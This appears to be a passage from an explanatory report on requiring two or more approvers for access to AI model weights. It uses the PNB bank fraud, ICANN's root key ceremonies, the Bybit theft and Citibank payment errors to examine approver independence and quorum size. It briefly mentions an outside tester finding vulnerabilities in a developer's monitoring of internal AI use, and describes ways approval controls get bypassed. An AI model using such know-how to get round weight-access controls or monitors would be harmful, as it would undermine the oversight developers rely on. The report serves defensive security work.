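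Two of the candidate projects that Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists in February 2026 are closer to weight custody. One was a pilot in which staff would do all their work with models, including research and training, through controlled interfaces instead of handling raw weights. The other was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles. Anthropic began with two other projects, a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a method of checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The controlled-interface pilot would probably have helped the approval rule more, because approvers would have had fewer requests to review.

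### Other developers' texts

OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that it requires multi-party approval for access to storage that holds the weights of sensitive research models. The access lapses unless someone renews it. Like RAND, OpenAI does not specify whether the requester counts as one of the parties.

Five other developers published safety frameworks in 2025 that address weight theft: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Developers revise these documents often, so later editions may be more specific than the wording below.

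| Developer and year of text | Wording on access to weights | Attackers or RAND level named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | A second employee approves each employee's request | Most non-state attackers and insiders without access; SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Multi-party approval for storage of sensitive research weights; no number given | None attached to the rule |
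| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Security in line with a RAND level | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities |
| Meta, 2025 | Access for a core research team, or for a small number of experts at the highest risk level | Hacking and theft in general |
| Microsoft, 2025 | For high-risk models, access mainly for core research, safety and security teams | Most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Amazon, 2025 | Measures to prevent unauthorized access to weights | No class of attacker attached to the aim |
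| xAI, 2025 | Security sufficient to prevent theft of critical model information | A motivated non-state actor |

Of these passages, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's specify a second approval. This is weak evidence about what the other companies do internally, since a company may have a strict rule and see no reason to publish it. But outsiders can't hold a company to an unpublished rule.

Google DeepMind's references to RAND's security levels could imply a multi-party approval requirement. RAND's multi-party measures begin at security level 3 (SL3), which Google DeepMind recommends for models that greatly accelerate AI research. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends only SL2. It asks only for security "generally aligned" with each level, so a developer could arguably follow the SL3 recommendation without requiring a second approver.

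### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act imposes security duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under the code, signatories must decide which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. They should also limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and audit access at least every six months. Multi-factor authentication requires two proofs of identity from one person, such as a password and a physical key, so a dishonest employee can supply both. The code does not require a second person's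 approval. Signatories may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objective.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives developers even more discretion. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties." The law does not specify how many people should approve access. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

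SB 53 can turn a voluntary approval rule into an enforceable one. If a company writes in its framework that two people approve every copy of the weights, then lets one administrator make copies alone, California's attorney general could take it to court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise only "appropriate access controls."

Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects its weights.

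### Who checks that the rule operates

A control can stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters for dangerous biological requests blocked nothing in the traffic from outside contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A similar fault in the approval rule for weights could let people access them without a second approval and leave no record.

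Outside auditors already check some security controls. Anthropic reported in 2025 that auditors had examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. A customer who learns only that the report exists can't tell whether the auditor examined any requests for access to model weights.

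Under its current policy, Anthropic will have outsiders review about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not how well those procedures worked. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report if it covers models that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. They would see almost all of the redacted text, including any caveats about two-party approval. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final report, so many people inside the company could object if it described the two-party approval rule misleadingly.

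Reading about a control does not test it. To do that, an examiner could pick 50 instances of access to the weights from the storage system's own records and look for a matching approval for each. Starting from the list of approvals instead would miss any access that bypassed the approval process.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but a bank examiner has legal authority over the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators,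 including who pays them and how to protect their independence.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR staff member spent three weeks earlier in 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. A tester could attack the controls on weight access in the same way, for example by submitting a request with a poor justification or by trying to approve their own request from a second account.

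OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor whose scope is how models behave may never look at who can copy them.

The US government has set deadlines for more general checks. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. Both deadlines implement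 a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. If the January standards require a second approval for access to the weights, the auditors could test that rule in the same way at all six companies.

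## Approver independence and the Punjab National Bank fraud

Two recorded approvals for each access to a developer's weights don't prove that two people made the decision. One person may have used both accounts, or the second person may not have been free to refuse. Investigators describe both problems at Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large Indian lender majority-owned by the government. PNB's procedures required several officials to handle each guarantee, but staff at one Mumbai branch issued unauthorized guarantees for six years before the fraud became public in February 2018.

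### How PNB issued guarantees

The fraud involved letters of undertaking, a type of bank guarantee. An Indian importer that wanted to borrow abroad, where interest rates were lower, could ask PNB to promise an overseas bank that PNB would repay the loan if the importer did not. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), an extradition ruling by Westminster Magistrates' Court in London, summarizes PNB officials' statements about the normal procedure. The importer applied with invoices, shipping papers and other documents, and the branch head approved the guarantee if the importer had a large enough credit limit or deposited 110% of the amount in cash.

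Staff in the foreign exchange department then sent the guarantee to the overseas bank over SWIFT, a network banks use to send each other instructions. They also recorded it in PNB's core banking system, which kept the bank's books. According to the Indian news site Firstpost, each SWIFT message should have involved at least three officials: a maker, a checker and an authorizer.

### What happened at the Brady House branch

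Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, joined the foreign exchange department of PNB's Brady House branch in April 2010. *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (Reuters, in Onmanorama, 2018) describes a 162-page report by PNB's internal investigators. They dated the first fake guarantees, worth $15.5 million, to March 2011. The guarantees were for companies controlled by the jeweler Nirav Modi. Someone of Shetty's rank could normally approve only 2.5 million rupees (roughly $40,000) alone, but Shetty had unlimited approval powers. The investigators did not explain how he got them.

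India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) eventually counted 1,214 fraudulent guarantees for Modi's companies, worth about $3.73 billion, according to *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Special CBI Court, Mumbai, 2025). The average guarantee was worth nearly 80 times Shetty's normal limit.

Shetty appears to have been both maker and checker. According to court documents and bank executives cited by Reuters in Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), he had passwords that let him both send and approve SWIFT messages. In at least some cases, a more junior official could do the same. A CBI source told The Wire that Modi's staff had logged in with bank officials' passwords to verify or authorize messages. That claim is weaker because it rests on one anonymous account of what suspects said under questioning.

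Shetty then left the guarantees out of the core banking system. PNB had not linked SWIFT to that system, so staff had to enter each guarantee in both by hand. Without the second entry, PNB's books showed no liability, even though the overseas bank had received a genuine SWIFT message and would lend against it. The paperwork disappeared too. An employee of Modi's group told investigators that he delivered application documents to Shetty and collected the bank's original set a few days later.

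The companies used new guarantees to repay loans taken out under old ones, which the London judge called a "Ponzi-like" structure. The $3.73 billion is therefore much larger than the loss. When Shetty retired on May 31, 2017, 150 of the guarantees, worth about 65 billion rupees ($1 billion), were still outstanding. A separate case, described in the Bombay High Court's *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2024), concerns another 71 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) in guarantees and letters of credit for companies linked to Modi's uncle, Mehul Choksi.

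The scheme collapsed in January 2018, when Modi's companies asked for new guarantees worth about $51 million. An assistant general manager wanted a full cash deposit first. He then learned that eight earlier guarantees were about to fall due and that the branch had neither system entries nor documents for them. PNB reported a fraud of about $44 million to the CBI on January 29. By February 16, the figure was $1.77 billion. That day, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, blamed delinquent employees and failed internal controls.

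Much of this account comes from prosecutors and their witnesses, and Indian courts have not yet decided the main cases. Shetty's lawyer says his client is not guilty. Modi denies wrongdoing, and his lawyers argued that PNB had knowingly given his companies unsecured credit for years. The London judge found this implausible, partly because the guarantees were missing from the bank's books, but he only had to decide whether Modi had a case to answer. In October 2026, a Mumbai court refused bail to one of Modi's aides before any verdict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nirav Modi Aide Denied Bail In PNB Fraud Case* (2026).

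### Five kinds of independence

At its most basic, independence means that the maker and the checker are different people. Two of Shetty's colleagues told Reuters that he declined to show others how to operate SWIFT, and one said that nobody used it in his absence (Firstpost, *RBI and other agencies missed warning signs*, 2018). For model weights, software can stop people from approving their own requests, but only if it links every account to its owner, including an engineer's administrator and test accounts.

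Approvers also need to keep their credentials to themselves, because someone who knows two people's passwords can act as both of them. A senior PNB executive told Reuters that sharing passwords was not best practice but happened on busy days: "You do somebody else's work, somebody else does your work." The physical security keys that Anthropic's employees use are harder to share, since the owner has to hand one over and do without it. But an approver going on holiday might still leave the key with a colleague to save the team trouble. A developer can reduce the temptation by having enough approvers on duty, and can require a fingerprint as well as the key.

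Separate reporting lines matter because a subordinate may not feel free to refuse. The CBI arrested a junior operator, Manoj Kharat, along with Shetty. Kharat's uncle told Reuters that his nephew was "just following orders of superiors." If so, Kharat's approval would have added little protection even had he kept his password to himself. A developer's software can check the organization chart and reject any approver who reports to the requester, directly or indirectly. The chart won't show every form of dependence, such as a junior researcher's need for a famous colleague's recommendation.

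Approvers also should not gain from a request going through. Prosecutors allege that people at Choksi's companies paid about 10 million rupees (roughly $160,000) into accounts of Shetty's friends and relatives. Shetty denies benefiting, according to the International Chamber of Commerce. If the allegation is true, the payments came to about one rupee for every 7,000 rupees in guarantees, so the price of an employee's help may have little to do with the value of what the employee guards.

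Colleagues who were not bribed might still have been reluctant to object. PNB's investigators found that Brady House was a star performer, largely because of its business with Modi's companies. Its import and export transactions reached $3.3 billion in the year to March 2017, 50% more than two years earlier. Modi's representatives spent hours in the office and sometimes ate lunch there. At an AI developer, a whole team may similarly want a request approved because a product launch depends on it, and an approver from that team could overlook a weak justification without being bribed.

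The last kind of independence is separate records. Shetty created the guarantees and decided whether they appeared in the books, so anyone who relied on the books saw only what he had entered. PNB's rules required staff to compare the SWIFT log with the core system every day, but the branch did not do so. The investigators concluded that this check alone would have exposed the fraud near its start. In 2017 the regional office received only two of the branch's 12 monthly reconciliation reports, but it still certified that the branch complied.

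In August 2016, after a similar fraud at another bank, the RBI had advised banks to consider linking SWIFT to their core systems and to require a third level of authorization for large transactions. PNB's technology division postponed the link until a planned software upgrade. The link would have been a better safeguard than the third authorization, because Shetty might have obtained a third password as easily as a second. The equivalent for model weights is a storage system that automatically logs every read and copy.

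Shetty's scheme had to stay hidden for years because the companies kept needing new guarantees, so a daily comparison of records would have stopped most of the losses. He also stayed at the branch for seven years, although PNB's limit was three years and it ordered his transfer three times. Separate records matter less for model weights than separate people and credentials, because a stolen copy can't be recalled.

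### Four possible approvers

These kinds of independence rule out some approvers but do not determine who should approve a particular request. Suppose a researcher asks to copy the full weights to a second computing cluster for three days to test whether a new compression method damages the model. The request may be genuine, but a compressed copy would be easier to steal.

A teammate is best able to judge whether the experiment is real, whether three days is reasonable and whether a smaller model would do. But they probably share the researcher's deadline, and they may want the same favor next week. They would likely miss problems outside the research, such as weak controls on the second cluster or a login from an unfamiliar laptop. A hacker who has broken into the tools the whole team uses may also control the teammate's account. That would be a common-cause failure, meaning one event that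 defeats several approvers at once.

The requester's manager can refuse more easily than a teammate and may know about a recent resignation or a dispute over pay. But the manager also has to deliver the project on time, so refusing could hurt them too. A manager who supervises 15 people may not know the experiment well enough to notice that it doesn't need the full weights. A manager's approval also provides no protection if the manager is part of the scheme. In the Choksi case, the CBI charged a chief manager at Brady House along with Shetty and Kharat, according to ThePrint, though the charges don't prove that the manager took part.

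A security officer can see the account's recent logins, the state of the laptop, the controls on the second cluster and any other requests from the same person. The officer's career doesn't normally depend on the compression project, but researchers may still apply pressure by complaining to executives that security is slowing them down. RAND recommends a security veto that works in practice to deal with such disputes. A security officer would probably miss a false reason, because nothing will look wrong if a dishonest researcher describes a plausible experiment and uses the right laptop and an approved cluster. Requests from the security department itself also need an approver from outside the department.

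Someone outside the company, such as an auditor or an embedded evaluator, has no boss or teammates there to please. But the company may pay the outsider, and it controls most of what the outsider sees. PNB used 18 external audit firms over seven years, so none could examine the bank for long. One auditor told Reuters that when he asked why Modi was getting so much credit, PNB executives told him to let it go that time.

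The RBI, which supervised PNB, had to rely on what the bank told it. In October 2016 it sent PNB an urgent questionnaire about SWIFT. According to the Special CBI Court, Mumbai, the bank falsely replied that all outgoing messages followed an entry in the core system. An outside approver for weights could likewise be misled by a well-written justification, and might not be available at short notice. Outsiders therefore seem better suited to rare decisions that a developer can plan weeks ahead, such as sending weights to another company, than to requests for access for a three-day experiment.

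### Separating need from security

The main objection to independent approvers is that the people who can most easily refuse a request are often the least able to judge it. A bank's checker can compare a payment with the customer's written instruction, but someone reviewing a research request has to judge whether the experiment needs the raw weights, and few people outside the team may be qualified to do that. An approver who doesn't understand the requests might refuse good ones and hold up research, then start approving everything after a few arguments. A former RBI official told Reuters that a bank's internal auditor sometimes "just blindly signs whatever is given to him."

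A developer can answer this objection by splitting the decision. One approver judges whether the researcher needs the weights, another judges whether the access would be secure, and both have to agree. Neither needs access to the weights, so the arrangement doesn't increase the number of people who could steal them.

The approver for need should be a researcher who understands the work but is on another team, with a different manager and no stake in the deadline. For the compression experiment, this approver would ask whether a smaller model would give the same answer, or whether the requester could run the test through a restricted interface. The approver for security should come from the security department and would call the requester to confirm that the request is real, check that the second cluster limits how much data can leave, and make sure the copy will be deleted after three days.

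Two approvers with different knowledge are harder to fool than two with the same knowledge. Two teammates might both overlook the second cluster's weak controls, and two security officers might both believe in an experiment that makes no scientific sense. If one approver comes from each group, a dishonest researcher needs a story that convinces a specialist and a request that looks normal to the security department.

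PNB's procedure divided the work in a similar way, with the branch head judging the customer's credit and the foreign exchange staff handling the message. It failed because staff could send a guarantee over SWIFT without the branch head's approval. A developer's storage system must therefore release the weights only after confirming both approvals. The software should also choose the approvers, because requesters who choose their own will tend to pick whoever asks the fewest questions.

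The split is harder to arrange at a small developer, where only one team may understand the research. A teammate may then have to judge whether the researcher needs access, so the developer has to rely more on the security approver. At any developer, each approver may also assume that the other has checked something. For example, the decision to let the researcher keep the compressed copy after the experiment involves both research and security, so the developer should assign it to one approver in writing.

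Neither approver can detect a researcher who has a genuine experiment and also intends to steal the weights, because the need is real and nothing about the account or the cluster looks unusual. To stop that researcher, the developer has to restrict what anyone can do once they have access, for example by applying RAND's output limits or having a second person present during the work.

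## Number of approvers, the Bybit theft and the internet's root key

With one approver for need and another for security, each request gets two approvals. A developer could require three or five instead, and must also decide how many people are eligible to approve. Engineers call such a rule k of n, meaning that an action goes ahead once any k of the n eligible people approve it. Under a 3-of-7 rule, a thief has to corrupt or deceive three people, while the developer can keep working with four approvers away. A larger k makes both theft and ordinary work harder. A larger n makes it easier to find approvers, but also gives a thief more potential accomplices.

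In 2020, the operator of the internet's root key struggled to bring together the three keyholders it needed. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit easily got the three signatures it required in 2025, but still lost about $1.5 billion.

### Building the quorum into a key

An administrator may be able to change the number of approvals that software requires, so a developer can instead build the quorum into a cryptographic key. A bank can do the same with a vault combination by splitting it into two numbers that add up to it and giving one to each of two officers, but the bank is locked out if either officer falls ill. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of secret sharing that avoids this problem by dividing a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

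Suppose a bank wants any two of three officers to be able to open a vault whose combination is 482913. The bank picks a random number, such as 1204. It adds this number to the combination once for the first officer, twice for the second and three times for the third, so they receive 484117, 485321 and 486525. The first and third officers' numbers differ by 2408, which is twice the random number. They subtract half of that difference, 1204, from the first officer's number to get the combination.

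On a graph, the three shares lie on a straight line that starts at the combination. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the combination, but one share alone fits a line starting at any number. For a quorum of three, the bank would use a curve that takes three points to determine. In this small example, an officer might guess that the combination is close to their own share. Real schemes prevent this by using much larger random numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.

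### The root key ceremonies

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Cryptographic signatures let computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. IANA, part of the nonprofit ICANN, manages this key. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony that normally produces three months of signatures.

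The key stays inside hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to insert smart cards to activate a module, and a quorum to remain present while it is active. The officers cannot be affiliated with ICANN, with its subsidiary that operates the key, or with Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA prints in the policy. Protection therefore depends on custody of the cards. They stay in deposit boxes at the site, and the officers keep the keys to the boxes.

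IANA requires a larger quorum to recover the key if the modules fail. Seven other people hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and recovery takes five of them. The higher threshold makes sense partly because recovery should almost never happen. It also makes sense because people who combine their shares can rebuild a secret, whereas the crypto officers only switch on a device that never shows them the key. But losing three shares would make recovery impossible. IANA checks every year that the holders still have their shares, and *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that IANA will plan a new split if more than one goes missing.

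Each site has its own seven crypto officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* currently lists 14 people from 13 countries. Coming from so many countries makes it harder for them to conspire, but also harder to gather. IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case a flight is late.

The day before a root key ceremony was due in El Segundo in February 2020, staff found that they could not open one of the safes, as IANA's head, Kim Davies, announced in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock, and staff guarded the site in shifts. The ceremony started about three days late, which was the first delay in ten years according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). No choice of k and n would have opened the safe, but IANA could have moved the ceremony to the Virginia site, which has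 a full set of equipment.

The pandemic then threatened the quorum. IANA had scheduled the next ceremony for April 23 in Virginia. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that three of that site's seven officers lived in the United States, and only two of them could attend on that date. ICANN considered finding a date that suited all three, but this left "no safety margin" if one fell ill. Without new signatures, DNS security checks would have started to fail in July, which ICANN expected to cause widespread outages around the world. *The Best Laid Plans…*, by Damas, one of the officers, recalls that people had long worried about the US closing its borders, but nobody had expected a virus to be the reason.

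ICANN held the ceremony in California with only seven people on site. Four officers mailed their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident bags, and different ICANN employees held them. The officers watched a livestream and could raise concerns during the ceremony. The group produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so nobody would need to meet again in 2020, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*.

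The ceremony used enough credentials, but employees of a single organization held all of them. When IANA first raised the idea, Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN accepted that trust might suffer, and relied on the livestream and an outside auditor to limit the damage. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on film if the officers cannot come and there is no time to send their keys. It is therefore physically possible for ICANN's staff to use the key alone, but the 3-of-7 rule makes it difficult to do so unnoticed.

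The risk of being noticed is a weaker deterrent to stealing model weights, because a thief may not mind being caught once the copy has left the developer's systems. IANA can also replace a root key, whereas a developer can't recall stolen weights. IANA generated the latest key in April 2024 and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, said in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the change went as planned, although ICANN had received reports that it affected some systems.

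### Three signatures at Bybit

Bybit kept a large reserve of the cryptocurrency ether in a "cold" wallet, meant for money that rarely moves. The program controlling the wallet required three signatures for any transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) gives this threshold but not the number of people eligible to sign. In wallets of this type, whoever proposes a transaction normally signs it at the same time, so only two other people have to agree.

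The signers proposed and reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. Hackers working for North Korea got into the computer of a Safe developer and added code to the page. It worked normally for other customers, but when a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet on February 21, 2025, the code did the following:

1. It kept a copy of the transfer that the signer meant to approve.
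2. It sent a different instruction to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key.
3. Once the signer confirmed on the device, it attached the signature to the original transfer and passed both on for the next signer to review.

The substituted instruction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the hackers had written, so they could then empty the wallet without further signatures. In effect, three people approved removing the three-signature rule while believing they were approving a routine transfer.

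Each signer had two chances to notice the fraud. On the web page, they all seem to have seen the transfer they expected. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarizes a livestream in which Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that he signed last, that everyone saw the correct address and data, and that the page was at Safe's real web address. Rivas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the hackers' code.

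The hardware wallet received the altered instruction, but a signer might not have understood it. Some devices would have displayed long strings of characters, with one field changed from 0 to 1 to tell the wallet to run outside code. Others could not display the contents in readable form. Bybit had also approved a legitimate instruction with the same setting in January, so even a signer who spotted the 1 might have thought it was normal. Zhou said he did not check the data on his device before signing, but his account doesn't establish what the other signers did.

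A larger quorum probably would not have prevented the theft. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the signers used the same compromised interface, so a fourth and a fifth signer would have seen the same false page. Calling the person who proposed the transaction would not have helped either, because that person did want to make a transfer.

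### The odds of collusion

The Bybit theft did not require a dishonest signer, but a quorum mainly defends against dishonest approvers. Some arithmetic with illustrative probabilities gives a rough idea of how well it works. Suppose each person in an approver pool has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of everyone else.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that nobody in a pool of 20 is corrupt is 0.99^20, or about 81.8%, and the chance that exactly one person is corrupt is about 16.5%. That leaves about a 1.7% chance of two or more corrupt people, who could defeat a rule that requires two approvals. In a pool of 100, that chance is 26%.

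The table also gives the chance that a developer can find enough approvers at a given moment if each is available 70% of the time. The pools of 20 and 100 match RAND's smallest and largest caps on the number of people with access to the weights.

| Rule | Chance that the pool has enough corrupt members | Chance of finding a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.003% | 97% |
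| 5 of 7 | 0.0000002% | 65% |
| 2 of 20 | 1.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 20 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 100 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 100 | 8% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that requires two approvals from a pool of 100 could make collusion harder by adding a third approval or by shrinking the pool. A third approval reduces the risk from 26% to 8%. Cutting the pool to 20 people reduces it to 1.7% without adding work to each request. Pool size matters so much because 100 people can form 4,950 pairs, while 20 people can form only 190.

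These figures overstate the danger in one respect. Two corrupt people in a pool of 100 may never find out about each other, and if software picks two approvers at random for each request, it will choose that pair only once in 4,950 requests on average. Much of the benefit of random selection disappears if requesters can cancel and resubmit until they get the approvers they want, so the developer should limit or investigate repeated attempts.

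In another respect, the figures are too optimistic, because one approver's corruption is unlikely to be fully independent of another's. A spy agency that has recruited one approver may use that person to identify and recruit a second. A larger quorum still forces the agency to approach more people, any of whom might report it.

### The cost of waiting

If the developer requires three of seven approvers to agree, about 29 requests in every 1,000 would have to wait for a quorum. If it required five, about 350 would. A research team that needs access several times a day would hardly tolerate that many delays and might look for ways around the rule. A long wait matters much less for events the developer can plan, such as copying the weights to a new data center, so a third approver is easier to justify there than for everyday requests.

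The developer could reduce delays by enlarging the pool. Going from 3 of 7 to 3 of 20 makes it almost certain that three people are available, but raises the chance of having three corrupt members about thirtyfold. With a small pool, a developer might do better to put approvers on a rota, so that those on duty are available much more than 70% of the time.

Approvers' availability isn't fully independent either. In April 2020, the same travel restrictions kept most of the root key officers away, a risk ICANN could learn very little about from how often one officer misses a flight. IANA now lists only one American among the seven Virginia officers, so a ceremony with only US-based officers would probably be even harder to arrange than in 2020. An AI developer's approvers might all be at the same company retreat or lose access to the same login system. The developer can spread them across offices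 and time zones, but it also needs a plan for when a whole group is unreachable.

### One event that defeats every approver

The 0.003% risk for a 3-of-7 rule covers only separate acts of corruption. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a falsified approval page, that lets a thief get all the approvals at once. The total risk would rise to about 0.103%, with about 97% of it coming from the common-cause failure.

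Requiring five approvals instead of three would now lower the total only from 0.103% to 0.100%, while the chance of finding a quorum would fall from 97% to 65%. Halving the chance of the shared failure would cut the total almost in half without requiring anyone else to approve. The figures depend on invented inputs, but the pattern holds whenever a shared failure is much more likely than several separate betrayals. Once a quorum makes those betrayals very unlikely to succeed, adding approvers helps little unless they have another way of finding out what they are approving.

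A developer could give its approvers a second display that also has a 0.1% chance of being false. If the two displays fail independently, both will be false in one case in a million. The risk from corrupt approvers, about 34 in a million, would then be larger than the risk from false displays.

This only works if every quorum includes someone who uses the second display. If five of the seven approvers look only at the usual page and two use the second display, a thief who controls the usual page can get three approvals from the five. The developer could have every approver check both displays, or require at least one approval to come through the separate system. The two systems should also have different administrators and run on different machines, because a single break-in might otherwise falsify both.

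The second display has to describe the request that the storage system will actually carry out. For example, the approval page might describe a three-day copy to an approved research cluster while the underlying request sends the weights to a server outside the company. A separate device could read the destination from the underlying request and show it in plain words. The approver would then sign that exact request, and the storage system would refuse any other. Bybit's hardware wallets received the real instruction but did not translate it into terms a busy signer could easily understand.

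Rivas and colleagues suggest two further defenses that don't depend on what signers notice. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that could only make transfers, so that nobody could use a transfer request to replace the program. It could also have had a separate internal service check each transaction against fixed rules. A developer could similarly prevent requests to copy weights from changing the approval rule, and have the storage system reject any destination not on a short list, even if every approver has agreed. Someone would still have to approve additions to the list, but these would be rare enough for several people to check them carefully.

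## Approval without scrutiny in Citigroup's mistaken Revlon payment

The Bybit signers approved a theft because hackers had falsified their screens. Approvers can make an equally expensive mistake even when the screen is accurate and everyone is honest. In August 2020, Citigroup's banking subsidiary, Citibank, meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million, even though three people had to approve the payment.

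### Three approvals for one payment

Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, responsible for passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders, according to Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022). Revlon was moving some lenders into a new loan and had to pay them the interest due on the old one. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. Staff therefore entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and set Flexcube to send the principal to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest would leave the bank.

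Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, described the bank's "six-eye" procedure:

1. A contractor in India, the maker, entered the payment in Flexcube.
2. A second contractor in India, the checker, reviewed the maker's entries.
3. A Citibank manager in Delaware, the approver, reviewed the transaction and authorized it.

The Flexcube screen had three relevant fields, labeled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in all three to keep the principal inside the bank. The maker entered it only under PRINCIPAL, which sounds like the right place, and the checker and the approving manager also mistakenly believed that was enough. When the checker emailed the manager for approval, he mentioned that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

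Flexcube then displayed a warning that "funds will be sent out of the bank", with a prompt to continue or stop. The warning was expected because the interest did have to leave the bank. It gave no amount, so it would have looked the same for $8 million as for $900 million. The checker continued, and staff discovered the mistake the next day.

All three people checked the entry against what they thought it should be, and it matched. A fourth reviewer with the same mistaken belief would probably have approved it too. None of the three compared the total about to leave the bank with the total that should have left. That comparison would have exposed the mistake even to someone who didn't know Flexcube's fields.

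In 2021 Judge Furman ruled that ten asset managers could keep about $500 million for their clients. The Second Circuit overturned that decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) because, as Lincoln Daily News reported, the debt was not due for another three years.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup made a much larger mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. Citigroup told the Federal Reserve and the OCC about this "near miss," according to CNBC's *Another 'near miss'* (2025).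 The bank said the error did not affect it or the client, according to Lake's *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (2025).

Unlike the error in the Revlon payment, this one would have been obvious to anyone who read the amount, which was nearly three times what the US economy produces in a year. The third employee may have been no more careful than the first two, but was looking at the bank's balances, where the mistake had a visible effect, instead of at the transaction itself. The bank could also have set its software to reject any amount above a fixed limit, without relying on anyone to notice.

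### Second checks in hospitals

Banks rarely publicize the errors their checkers catch, so two famous mistakes don't show how often second checks work. Hospitals have better evidence, since many require a second nurse to check medicines before a patient gets them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says what the answer should be, much as the Citibank checker did in his email.

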